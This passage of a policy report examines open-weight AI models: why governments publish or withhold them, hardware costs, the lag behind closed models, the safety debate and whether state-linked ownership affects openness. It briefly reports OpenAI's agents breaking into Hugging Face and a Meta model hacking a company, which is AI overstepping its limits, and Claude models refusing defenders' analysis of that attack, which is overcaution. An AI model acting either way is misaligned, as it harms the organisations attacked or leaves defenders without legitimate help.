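A more cynical explanation is that governments give these models away because they couldn't sell them. The Technology Innovation Institute placed its own Falcon 180B behind GPT-4, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses and likes Apertus, told Swissinfo that Apertus's first version was about two years behind the best American models at launch.

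That estimate may even be generous. Apertus 70B scored 69.6% on MMLU after chatbot training, almost exactly what OpenAI reported for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 scored 86.4% in March 2023, two and a half years before Apertus came out. The developers asked the questions in different ways, so the scores are only roughly comparable, but small differences in method wouldn't account for 17 points.

Imanol Schlag, one of the leaders of the Apertus project, said it was "not about competing with frontier models from private companies", according to CSCS (2026). That may well have been the plan from the beginning, but a developer whose model could not compete would probably say the same thing.

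Mistral's history partly fits the cynical explanation. It published its first models in 2023. In February 2024 it released Mistral Large but kept the weights private. The company ranked that model second only to GPT-4 among those available through a commercial service. By the time it published Mistral Large 3 under Apache 2.0 in December 2025, its rivals had moved well ahead. So Mistral was most protective of its flagship when the company was closest to the frontier. But it also kept Mistral Medium 3 closed in May 2025, when that model was far from the best available, probably because businesses would still pay for it.

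If trailing were enough to make a state publish, weaker state-funded models would nearly all be open, and several aren't:

- Humain runs its chatbot on a 34-billion-parameter version of ALLaM, but the Saudi authorities published only the 7-billion-parameter version.
- Aramco, Saudi Arabia's state oil company, announced a 250-billion-parameter model in 2024 for its own use. It trained the model on decades of company records, which it has good reason to keep private.
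- The Dutch government put €13.5 million into GPT-NL, a model whose developers planned to offer it under paid licences and share some of the income with the publishers that supplied text.

None of these models was close to the frontier. Their owners kept them closed because of revenue, confidential data or deals with copyright holders, the same reasons a private company might have.

In January 2025 Linagora, a French software company with public support, put a chatbot called Lucie online. It took the chatbot down within days, after users shared its absurd answers, including one about cows' eggs, but the model's weights stayed public.

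Trailing the frontier therefore gives a government fewer reasons to withhold a model, but the government still needs a reason to publish it. It gives up little revenue because few people would pay for the model, and it has less reason to worry about what strangers will do with it because they can already download stronger ones. None of these countries' governments has yet faced the harder decision of whether to release a model it funded that is among the world's best.

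### Openness as a setting

Singh and Sengupta, who work at the consulting firm Accenture but write in a personal capacity, offer a formal way to think about that decision. They treat openness as a setting, O, that a government chooses anywhere between 0 (complete isolation) and 1 (full participation in international networks). The government tries to maximise

W = αS + (1 − α) g ln(1 + kO) − λpO.

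S, the country's control over its own AI, is a weighted average of four things the government can spend money on: data, computing, models, and local languages and values. α is the weight the government gives to this control relative to the benefits of openness.

The middle term represents those benefits, such as foreign talent and shared research. The numbers g and k set how large they are and how quickly they level off. The logarithm makes the first steps towards openness more valuable than later ones. The last term is the harm from exposure to foreigners, where p is the harm from each extra step towards openness and λ is how much the government worries about it.

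The best setting is the point where one more step brings as much benefit as cost:

O* = (1 − α)g ÷ (λp) − 1/k,

with any result below 0 counted as 0 and any result above 1 counted as 1. Suppose α is 0.7, g is 1 and k is 4. If λp is 0.5, the best setting is 0.6 − 0.25 = 0.35. If λp falls to 0.3, it rises to 0.75.

Singh and Sengupta's formula doesn't establish their conclusion that complete isolation or full openness is rarely best. With the same numbers, the formula gives full openness as the best choice if λp is 0.24 or less, and complete isolation if λp is 1.2 or more. Whether real governments fall between those limits depends on quantities that nobody has measured.

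The formula also implies that governments that care more about control should choose less openness. Singh and Sengupta believe Saudi Arabia and the UAE care strongly about control, yet Abu Dhabi publishes some of the world's most open models. They explain this by pointing to safeguards that make exposure less harmful, including G42's assurance agreement with Microsoft.

The formula is hard to apply to open-weight models, partly because its "openness" covers much more than publishing weights. It also includes renting foreign cloud services and joining research projects, so a country could score highly while keeping every model closed. To apply the formula to weights alone, g would have to stand for the value of outside users and improvements, and p for lost revenue and the harm that others could do with the model.

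This reading of the formula makes the cynical explanation clearer. As a model gets closer to the frontier, p rises because more revenue is at stake and the potential harm is greater. But g rises too, because a better model attracts more users. If both doubled, the best setting would stay the same, so a government would become more secretive only if p grew faster than g.

If one of South Korea's teams reaches 95% of the frontier's performance, the ministry will have to decide whether it still wants the weights published, and the company that built the model will have much more to lose by agreeing. South Korea may be the first country to face this decision.

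## Do open-weight releases spread capability?

Open-weight releases spread capability, but unevenly. Anyone with a recent computer can run a useful small model. Running one of the largest takes a server that costs about $175,000 a year to rent, and training a new one costs far more. But once a developer publishes a model, the developer, its shareholders and governments cannot recall the copies.

### The argument for openness

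On 24 July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging US officials not to restrict open models prematurely. Officials were reportedly considering whether to ban American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. Scott, writing for the news site Truthout, counted 25 signatory organisations at first and more than 270 by 3 August.

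The signatories argue that a hospital or small company with its own copy of a model can adapt it, keep its data in-house and avoid depending on a single provider. Many organisations can offer services based on the same model, so they compete and prices fall. The signatories also consider it dangerous for a whole economy to rely on a few closed models, because outsiders can't see how those models might fail.

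Four days later, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made a more political version of the argument in a Wall Street Journal article, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). He asked whether superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would be "centralized and restricted to a few institutions" or available to everyone, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026). On 10 August, days after a Meta model hacked another company, he returned to the subject in a 6,500-word essay, according to Chan and Ortutay's *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026).

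The argument that open-weight releases spread capability holds only if people can get a model, run it, change it and stop relying on the company that supplied it. It also requires that no owner or government can take the model away.

### Getting a copy and running it

Getting a copy of an open-weight model is easy. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, hosts more than 2 million of them. Some developers ask users to accept conditions or give their details first, but most downloads don't require this. The largest models can take longer to download, since one with 1.05 trillion parameters takes up about 1,050 gigabytes at 8 bits per parameter, or about a day's download on a 100-megabit connection.

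Running a model that size is harder, because all its weights have to fit in the memory of the chips that run it:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8.

The example model needs 1,050 GB of memory at 8 bits and 525 GB at 4 bits. A common server has eight 80 GB chips, or 640 GB in total, so only the 4-bit version fits. That leaves 115 GB of working memory for the text of every conversation the server is handling.

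At $2.50 per chip per hour, the price assumed for Apertus earlier, the server would cost $20 an hour, or about $175,000 a year if it ran continuously. Few individuals could afford that, but many hospitals and medium-sized companies could. A researcher could run a five-hour experiment on the server for $100.

None of the top open models runs on a laptop, as Ferrari (2026) points out in *The best AI you can own is Chinese*. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and needs well over a terabyte of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. The table applies the formula to models of several sizes.

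| Model | Parameters | Memory at 8 bits | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware for the 4-bit version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Muse Glimmer | 30 billion | 30 GB | 15 GB | A PC with one good graphics card |
| Largest model for a new high-end laptop | About 120 billion | 120 GB | 60 GB | A laptop with 128 GB of shared memory |
| Worked example | 1.05 trillion | 1,050 GB | 525 GB | One server with eight 80 GB chips |
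| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB | Three of those servers |

Three servers would cost $60 an hour, or about $526,000 a year. A newer server with eight 288 GB chips could hold K3 by itself, but each of its chips would cost more to rent.

Most people will rent access to a model this large instead, which gives the host as much control over them as the developer of a closed model would have. The advantage of an open model is that several companies can host it, so a customer who dislikes one host can switch to another without changing models.

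### Adapting a model and leaving its supplier

Adapting a model usually costs far less than building one. In one common method, the user leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers that adjust the model's behaviour. These additions can be as small as a few megabytes, and people share them separately from the model.

Open-weight releases can spread capability widely, as happened after the image generator Stable Diffusion was released in 2022. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) studied about 2.2 billion downloads from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads before late 2022. After Stable Diffusion came out, thousands of hobbyists published adapted versions and artistic styles for it, and the share of downloads going to developers outside the top 20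 eventually rose from 20% to more than 50%.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's staff first tried to analyse the attack with two of Anthropic's closed models, Claude Opus and Fable, but the models refused much of the work because their safeguards treated studying an attack like carrying one out. This gave the staff an unusually strong reason to switch suppliers. They then made progress with a compressed version of Z.ai's GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, according to Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026).

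The US government's June order to Anthropic had already shown why a customer might want its own copy of a model, since Anthropic's customers could only wait for officials to reverse the order. A similar order to Z.ai would not have affected anyone running GLM-5.2 on their own machines.

Running a model privately also keeps records of its use away from the developer. In January 2026 a US judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations to news organisations that were suing it, Ferrari reported. A company that runs its own model avoids this risk, although a court could still order the company to hand over its records.

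A user who leaves one supplier still depends on others. The chips probably come from Nvidia, and improvements to the model come from whoever trains the next version. The user also inherits choices the developer made in training, such as the political limits in Chinese models.

### How far behind are open models?

Open models spread more capability the closer they are to the best closed ones, and they are now only months behind. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into a single index. It found that between January and May 2026 the most capable open-weight models were an average of four months behind closed ones. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

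Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, for example, scored 151.6 when it came out in April 2026. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier. These scores are estimates, and the plausible range for Kimi K2.6 is about 148 to 159, so the lag for any one model is uncertain.

The gap is generally wider in hacking. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's page *Open-weight models* estimated a gap of six to seven months that October.

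| Skill | Date of estimate | How far open models trailed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | October 2025 | About 3 months | Epoch AI |
| General | May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | Most of 2025 | 6 to 10 months | AISI |
| Hacking | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months | Epoch AI |
| Hacking | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |

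Both hacking estimates for 2026 put open models still well behind closed ones. The US testing centre, CAISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight hacking model when it came out, but significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 in a joint British and American evaluation but was also a long way behind the American leaders, The Decoder reported. The two estimates come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has started to widen again.

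The closed developers are further ahead than these lags suggest, because the lags cover only models that people outside the company could test. In late July OpenAI said that a version of Astra it had not yet released had helped make progress on ten open mathematical problems.

The lag matters more for some purposes than others. A company that wants a model to sort invoices can use one that is seven months out of date. Someone defending a computer network has those seven months to prepare before attackers can download a model with the new hacking abilities. AISI warned that this time was getting shorter, according to The Decoder.

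Capability takes longer to reach people's own computers, but the delay is still short. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from up to a year earlier. An ability that first needed a data centre may therefore run on a personal computer within a year.

### Who builds on open models?

Nobody has a complete record of who uses open models, because people who download the weights can run them indefinitely without telling anyone. Hugging Face's download counts are the best substitute, and Longpre and colleagues cleaned them up by counting each user only once a day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads.

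Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025, and American developers for 15.8%, the first time China had been ahead. These figures don't show which countries the models were downloaded in. Together the two shares also cover less than a third of downloads. Most of the rest went to models from individuals and online groups with no identified country.

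Some of those individuals and groups mainly repackaged other developers' models to run well on personal computers. One of them, lmstudio-community, had the most downloads of any developer that year, at 16.4%. It and two similar groups accounted for over 22% of downloads. These intermediaries make it much easier for people to run models at home, but counting them as developers makes model production look less concentrated than it is.

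The researchers also measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which economists calculate by squaring every developer's share and adding the results:

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ².

H is the sum of the squares of each developer's share of downloads. If two developers each had half, H would be 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and if ten had a tenth each, it would be 0.1. The index for open models fell sharply after 2022 as downloads spread among more developers. It rose again in 2025 as new leaders emerged, with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen together taking 14% of recent downloads.

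The sizes of the downloaded models are a better guide to how far advanced capability has spread. The average grew from 827 million parameters in 2023 to about 20 billion in 2025, but the median grew only from 326 million to 406 million. So half of all downloads in 2025 were of models with 406 million parameters or fewer, which need less than a gigabyte of memory. Kimi K3 is nearly 7,000 times as large as the median model. Many of the small models are useful for sorting text or recognising images, but their download counts don't show who can use a model like K3.

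Download counts can also make large models look less important than they are. A hosting company may download K3 once and then offer it to a million customers, while a hobbyist may download the same small model every day for a week.

Chinese models are also the most popular starting point for building other models. In September 2025, 63% of new adapted models on Hugging Face were based on a Chinese model, according to *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). But closed models still had 80% of usage and 95% of revenue in research cited by Longpre and colleagues, even though open models cost about a sixth as much to deploy.

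### Does training stay with a few companies?

In 2024 David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argued in *Nature* that even the most open AI systems do little to reduce the concentration of power in the industry. A user can study and adapt a model whose weights are published, but a few companies still control the computing, data and software needed to build another. West helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group that has long campaigned against this concentration.

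Scott applies the same criticism to the July letter. He notes that Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which lead the markets for AI chips and cloud computing, all signed it. A hospital that stops paying OpenAI and runs an open model may pay two of these companies instead.

Investment figures also support this view. OpenAI and Anthropic received over 60% of the venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital*.

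Open weights have also helped new developers, although the critics are right that far fewer organisations can make a leading model than can use one. Thinking Machines Lab, an American company founded by a former OpenAI executive, released the 975-billion-parameter Inkling in July 2026. The company has disclosed that some of Inkling's training drew on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and Ferrari calls Inkling the strongest Western open-weight model. More than a dozen Chinese organisations were publishing capable models by late 2025, according to Meinhardt and colleagues, and many had started by building on Meta's Llama.

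This help is also less complete than it used to be. Longpre and colleagues found that models whose developers had made their training data available accounted for 79% of downloads in 2022 and about 39% in 2025.

Spreading the use of a model matters even when only a few developers can produce one. Few companies make passenger aircraft, but it matters a great deal whether two airlines or two hundred can buy them. However, if the few developers that can train a leading open model stop releasing new ones, everyone else will be left with the last version released.

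### Can anyone undo a release?

Dario Amodei set out the main safety objection in a July post for Anthropic. He wrote that developers cannot easily apply safeguards to open-weight models or monitor their use, and cannot withdraw them after release. The letter's signatories agree with much of this, including that developers cannot control weights once they are published and that modified versions are hard to trace.

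They disagree over who benefits more. The signatories believe that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that more people examining a model will make it safer. Hugging Face's experience with GLM-5.2 supports them. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, says a system that stops one attack can prevent millions more. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the non-profit SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

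Firefox illustrates the problem because its code is public, so anyone can see a security fix before most users have received the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. The attacks required only one click from the user. Firefox's developers could use the same model to find flaws sooner, but they would also have to deliver updates to all users before attackers could turn the fixes into attacks.

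Biology is more worrying. Amodei fears that a sufficiently capable model could help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while making and distributing a vaccine takes years. If he is right, giving everybody the same model would help attackers much more than defenders. Nobody has shown that a current open-weight model can do this, but if someone discovered that a model could after its release, it would be too late to keep it from attackers.

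The signatories want protections linked to "real and demonstrated harms". That rule is reasonable for a closed model, whose developer can add a safeguard after the first incident, but poor for an open one, because the harm may appear only after thousands of people have copied the weights.

Amodei calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. Instead of a ban, he wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to have to pass safety tests before release. Testing at that stage addresses the problem better than a ban or waiting for harm, because developers can't make the weights private again after release. The White House's voluntary testing framework reportedly did not cover open models at first, even though testing before release matters most for them.

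A developer's tests may also miss a dangerous ability that a user later discovers by retraining the model or connecting it to better tools. In the joint evaluation of Kimi K3, the model's safeguards did not stop it from helping to develop attacks, so users did not need to remove them to get this help.

Keeping a model closed doesn't eliminate the risk either. OpenAI's models were closed when its agents broke into Hugging Face, and a thief could steal any developer's weights. But OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew what they were doing, which it could not have done with copies running on computers it didn't control.

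A developer can also wait before publishing a model's weights. Meta declined to release the weights of Muse Spark earlier in 2026, citing safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI*. In August it promised to publish a version of Muse Spark 1.2. A few months of closed use give a developer time to see how people misuse a model, although customers may behave better when they know the company is watching.

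### Who gains from each position?

Most of the companies in this dispute have taken the side that suits their business. Nvidia sells more chips if thousands of organisations run their own models, and cloud companies rent them the servers. Anthropic sells access to models that nobody else can offer, and a free alternative puts pressure on its prices. Axios reported in *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* that Nvidia launched an alliance to promote open models for security three days after the letter.

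A company's financial interests are a reason to check its claims carefully, but they don't make the claims false. Some supporters of openness have little to gain from it. Fight for the Future (2026), a digital-rights group that has campaigned against Meta for years, said it "almost never agrees with Zuckerberg" but agreed with him about openness.

Ownership does not reliably predict the companies' positions. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's largest outside shareholders, yet both signed a letter that Anthropic did not. They may have signed partly because their cloud businesses benefit from open models, and Anthropic was evidently free to disagree with them. The signatories included several private investment firms but no sovereign wealth fund.

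OpenAI's position looks contradictory. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. OpenAI then signed the letter supporting open-weight models, apparently within days.

The two can be reconciled, because the letter does not ask anyone to publish their best model. OpenAI keeps its flagship closed but released a smaller open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, in August 2025. Its spokesperson told Axios that advances in Chinese models were "not an argument against openness" but showed the need for a national framework to evaluate new models quickly. So OpenAI supports open models in general but wants the government involved in decisions about the most powerful ones. It has not explained in detail how that would work.

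The closest thing to a real conflict is over distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. OpenAI has warned against it. The signatories defend it as a normal technique but oppose "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models". OpenAI can accept both statements as long as the legal limit is unsettled.

In September 2026 Nvidia confirmed that it was buying Hugging Face for $12.93 billion and promised to keep the site open. The purchase gives the largest supplier of AI chips control over the main place where people find open models. Nvidia has a strong commercial reason to keep its promise, since free models create demand for chips. But it could still rank models that run best on its hardware higher, and it would have to remove a model if American officials lawfully ordered it to.

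### What a government can still control

A government can't reach every copy of an open model, so to limit one it has to act on the people and companies around it. In 2025 Germany's data protection authority asked Apple and Google to remove DeepSeek's app from their stores, and Italy's regulator blocked DeepSeek from processing Italians' data. Both were worried about the app sending personal data to China. Neither measure affected people in either country who ran DeepSeek's weights on their own servers, which send nothing to China.

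Governments have more influence over the largest models because few people can run them at home. If the United States ordered Hugging Face and American cloud companies to drop Kimi K3, most American users would lose access, but a criminal group with three rented servers abroad could keep using it. Amodei similarly argues that banning American businesses from using open models would do little to stop the people he fears, since they are unlikely to be running legitimate American businesses. If the same companies dropped a model the size of Muse Glimmer, even casual users could keep running it on their own computers.

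State investors face the same limit. Buying shares in a developer, or even the entire company, gives a fund no power over the copies already in circulation. If the National AI fund persuaded DeepSeek to keep its next model closed, V4 would still be available under the MIT licence.

Stopping the next release can still have a large effect, because published models fall behind quickly. If open releases ended today and closed models kept improving, an open model that is four months behind now would be sixteen months behind in a year. People could adapt it and give it better tools, which would close some of the gap, but few of them could afford to train a replacement. Anyone who can persuade the leading open developers to stop therefore has considerable influence over which models the public can run a year later.

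The supply of open-weight models can change quickly. Alibaba had kept its top models closed since late 2025, but in July 2026, days after Xi Jinping praised open-source AI, it said it would publish the weights of Qwen3.8-Max. That autumn it released another flagship model without the weights. Users therefore have to go through Alibaba for the newest model, though they can keep any older models they already have.

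## Do companies with state-linked owners release less openly?

Companies with state-linked owners don't appear to release less openly. Among 13 leading developers, five of the nine with state-linked owners publish the weights of their strongest model, compared with one of the four without. But the sample is small, and a few doubtful cases greatly affect the comparison. The timing of investments is better evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic were closed before any state-linked investor bought a stake, and Meta closed its best model without having one. Only xAI's record somewhat supports the idea that state money discourages publication.

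### How the developers compare

The comparison depends heavily on how state-linked ownership is defined. It is minor below 10%, substantial from 10% to 50%, and full above 50% or at a public institution. A stake of unknown size counts as minor. The state must own part of the developer or its parent company, so a stake in a separate subsidiary doesn't count. The comparison also excludes stakes below 0.1% and those held by diversified funds like Norway's, because counting such funds would put almost every large listed company in the state-linked group.

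A developer counts as open if anyone could download its strongest general model at the end of November 2026. Older and smaller models don't count. The last column is "yes" if there is public evidence that an outsider tested one of the developer's flagship models for dangerous abilities before release. China's checks on political content don't qualify.

| Developer | State-linked ownership | Strongest model | Open-weight? | Outside test before release? |
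|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | None | Gemini 4 | No | Yes |
| Meta | None | Muse Wonder | No | Unknown |
| Alibaba | None | Qwen4-Max | No | Unknown |
| Thinking Machines Lab | None | Inkling | Yes | Unknown |
| OpenAI | Minor | GPT-6.2 Astra | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Minor | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | No | Yes |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Minor | Grok 4 series | No | Unknown |
| Mistral | Minor | Mistral Large 4 | Yes, but disputed | Unknown |
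| DeepSeek | Minor | V4 | Yes | Unknown |
| Moonshot | Minor | Kimi K3 | Yes | Unknown |
| Z.ai | Minor or substantial | GLM-5.3 | Yes | Unknown |
| MBZUAI | Full | K2 Horizon | Yes | Unknown |
| Humain | Full | ALLaM, 34-billion-parameter version | No | Unknown |

TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) confirms that the newest flagships from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Alibaba are all closed. Some of the other entries are harder to classify. Albania's government invested about $10 million in Thinking Machines in 2025, when the company was worth $12 billion, for a stake of about 0.08%, just under the threshold. Alibaba has a state shareholder only in a media subsidiary.

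Local-government investors put 2.8 billion yuan into Z.ai during 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues give the company's value late that year as about $5.6 billion, or 40 billion yuan. At that valuation, the investors' share would be 7%, but they probably bought at lower valuations, so it could have been more than 10%.

Mistral had announced Large 4 by mid-October but had not yet released its weights, according to Lambert's *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (2026). The table lists the model as open because Lambert says the weights are still to come.

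The evidence on testing is thin. American officials tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before its launch in July, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Returns To The Ring As Anthropic’s Cheaper AI Raises The Stakes*. American and British government institutes tested a Claude model in 2024, and Google gave the British institute early access to Gemini 3 in 2025. All three companies keep their best models closed, but this pattern partly reflects official policy. In August 2026 the Trump administration told developers it would not run its voluntary safety tests on open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *Meta launches new AI model as CEO Mark Zuckerberg champions open-weight push* (2026). Google has no state-linked owner by these rules, so outside testing doesn't depend on having one.

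### Ownership against openness

| | Strongest model open | Strongest model closed |
|---|---|---|
| No state-linked owner | 1: Thinking Machines | 3: Google, Meta, Alibaba |
| State-linked owner | 5: Mistral, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai, MBZUAI | 4: OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Humain |

So 56% of the developers with state-linked owners are open, compared with 25% of the others. Changing how one developer is classified can move these figures a long way:

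| Change | Open, no state-linked owner | Open, state-linked owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 of 4 (25%) | 5 of 9 (56%) |
| Mistral counts as closed | 1 of 4 (25%) | 4 of 9 (44%) |
| xAI counts as open because it published older models | 1 of 4 (25%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| Alibaba counts as state-linked | 1 of 3 (33%) | 5 of 10 (50%) |
| Thinking Machines counts as state-linked | 0 of 3 (0%) | 6 of 10 (60%) |
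| Any published language model makes a developer open | 4 of 4 (100%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

The last row counts every developer as open if it has published smaller or older models, because it would be unfair to apply that standard only to xAI. Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Humain then also count as open, which leaves Anthropic as the only closed developer and reverses the gap between the two groups.

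Even without these disputes, 13 developers would be too few. There are 715 ways to choose four developers from 13. Of those groups of four, 35 contain none of the six open developers and 210 contain exactly one. If ownership had nothing to do with openness, the chance that the group without state-linked owners would contain one open developer or none is therefore

(35 + 210) ÷ 715 = 34%.

A study would need about 40 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of this size, which is more than the industry has near the frontier. Developers also copy one another, so the 13 release policies aren't independent decisions.

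The result changes again when the countries are separated. None of the three American developers with state-linked owners is open, compared with one of the three without. In China, all three developers with state-linked owners are open, while Alibaba, which has no such owners, is not. State-linked ownership is therefore associated with less openness in the United States and more in China, and the Chinese companies account for much of the overall gap.

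### Which came first, the investor or the closed model?

Four American developers have release histories long enough to show whether they became more closed after state-linked investors arrived.

| Developer | First known state-linked investment | Weights published before it | Weights published since |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | March 2024 (Mubadala) | None | None |
| OpenAI | October 2024 (MGX) | GPT-2 in 2019, but not GPT-3 in 2020 or later flagships | gpt-oss, August 2025 |
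| xAI | December 2024 (MGX and the Qatar Investment Authority) | Grok-1, March 2024 | Grok 2, August 2025 |
| Meta | None by the rules above | Llama models from 2023; Muse Glimmer and Muse Spark Open in 2026 | Not applicable |

OpenAI offered GPT-3 only as a service from June 2020, more than four years before MGX invested. If an investor influenced that decision, it is much more likely to have been Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019 and took an exclusive licence to GPT-3 in September 2020. Ten months after MGX invested, OpenAI published its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift*, an opinion piece, attributes that release to alarm at China's progress.

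Anthropic has never published the weights of a Claude model, so its policy on releasing weights has not changed since state-linked investors took stakes in the company. Those investors can't have started the policy, though they may have reinforced it.

xAI's record is more complicated. xAI's *Open Release of Grok-1* (2024) announced the weights of a 314-billion-parameter model under Apache 2.0. This was a raw model without the extra training that makes a chatbot. Grok 2 came out as a closed model in August 2024, four months before MGX and the Qatari fund invested. xAI had therefore already stopped publishing its best model.

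A year later, xAI published that older model under its own licence. Musk called it Grok 2.5, but the European Open Source AI Index lists it as *Grok 2*. He said Grok 3 would follow in about six months (Çıtak, 2025, *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face*), and he confirmed the plan in February 2026 (TechBriefly, 2026, *Elon Musk confirms xAI will open source Grok 3 model*). In July, xAI had still not released the weights, according to 0dev's *Community questions Elon Musk's missed timeline for open sourcing Grok 3*, a brief summary of an online discussion.

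The delay between launching a model and publishing its weights grew from about four months for Grok-1 to 12 for Grok 2 and at least 17 for Grok 3. The longer delays became apparent after state-linked investors had arrived. MGX also joined xAI's $20 billion round in January 2026, just before the deadline for publishing Grok 3's weights (Ya Libnan, *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever*, 2026).

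The xAI case is the best evidence in the four histories that state money reduces openness, but it isn't strong. Musk repeated his promise after MGX's January investment, so the investment had not changed his stated plan. xAI also merged into SpaceX early that year, and SpaceX listed in June. Penchan, a personal website, argues that xAI first used openness to attract attention and researchers, then closed its models as it became a business with shareholders and valuable assets to protect. That would be a reason to withhold Grok 3 whether or not the shareholders were state-linked.

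Meta is a useful comparison because it made a similar change without a state-linked investor. After years of publishing Llama models, it launched a closed model, Muse Spark, in April 2026. Mint's *Meta open sources Muse Glimmer AI model* links the change to the reorganisation that created Meta Superintelligence Labs. In August, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a small open model. In October it launched its closed flagship, Muse Wonder, and within days released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters.

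When Meta released Muse Spark Open, it already had a better model, the closed Muse Spark 1.3. Lambert thinks the open model was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training. The open model's licence requires companies with revenue above $20 million a month to negotiate separate terms before using it in their products.

One way to estimate the effect of state money is to subtract the change at a similar company that didn't receive any. If an open flagship scores 1 and a closed one scores 0, both xAI and Meta went from 1 to 0:

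(0 − 1) − (0 − 1) = 0.

By this measure, state-linked investment had no effect on xAI's flagship. The companies differ more in how they handle their second-best models. Meta published one of its own within months, while xAI missed its deadline for publishing one that was already a year old. Comparing two companies can't establish the cause, but this difference is a better basis than the flagships for arguing that investors influenced xAI.

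The Chinese cases are no better evidence that state-linked ownership reduces openness. DeepSeek kept publishing after state investors arrived, and Z.ai opened its flagship model. Baidu's chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, but the company published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025. Meinhardt and colleagues suggest that the success of other companies' open models put Baidu under competitive pressure.

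### Explanations that need no state investor

Axios suggests that a company's source of revenue helps predict its position on open weights. Comparing Nvidia and Google is the best way to separate the effect of revenue from that of ownership, because neither has a state-linked owner by the rules above. Nvidia, which makes chips, publishes its Nemotron models, while Google sells access to Gemini and does not release the weights. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reported that Amazon, which rents out the computing power that open models run on, released its first open-weight model in December 2026. An analyst quoted in the article was unsure whether open models would bring in lasting revenue.

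Revenue doesn't explain every case. Alibaba is China's leading cloud provider and could profit the way Amazon does, yet it keeps Qwen4-Max closed. DeepSeek sells access to models that it also releases for free.

Distance from the frontier fits more of the evidence than state-linked ownership does. Google and Thinking Machines are both American, and neither has a state-linked owner that counts for this report. Google, which competes for the lead, keeps its best model closed, while Thinking Machines, which trails, releases openly. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that on 1 September the top four models in a widely used index were closed and the next four were open. A random ranking of four open and four closed models would produce that order once in 70 times, although models from the same developer aren't independent.

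The rule that developers near the frontier keep their best model closed, while the others publish theirs, fits 10 of the 13 developers in the table. The exceptions are Alibaba, Humain and xAI. Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Stock Rises Overnight* (2026) reports that Musk ranked xAI third in AI coding in September, behind Anthropic and OpenAI. A rule that developers with state-linked owners produce closed models, and those without produce open ones, fits only five. The frontier rule has an unfair advantage because it is easy to write a rule that fits known cases. It would be more convincing if it also predicted the next releases, for example if DeepSeek closed its models after catching up with OpenAI.

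Comparing OpenAI and DeepSeek helps separate the effects of national policy from those of ownership. Both have state-linked shareholders who, as far as is known, have little power over releases, but OpenAI is closed and DeepSeek is open. China's government has promoted open-source AI since its 2017 development plan. It has also encouraged universities and other academic organisations to consider open-source contributions when they assess researchers. Meinhardt and colleagues say such encouragement has been more important than direct subsidies for open models. But Alibaba operates under the same policy and keeps its flagship closed, so Chinese policy leaves companies a choice.

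Zuckerberg says American developers are at a disadvantage because they face more restrictions on training data. If he is right, those restrictions might make American open models worse. But they would affect closed models too, so they don't explain why a company would keep its weights private.

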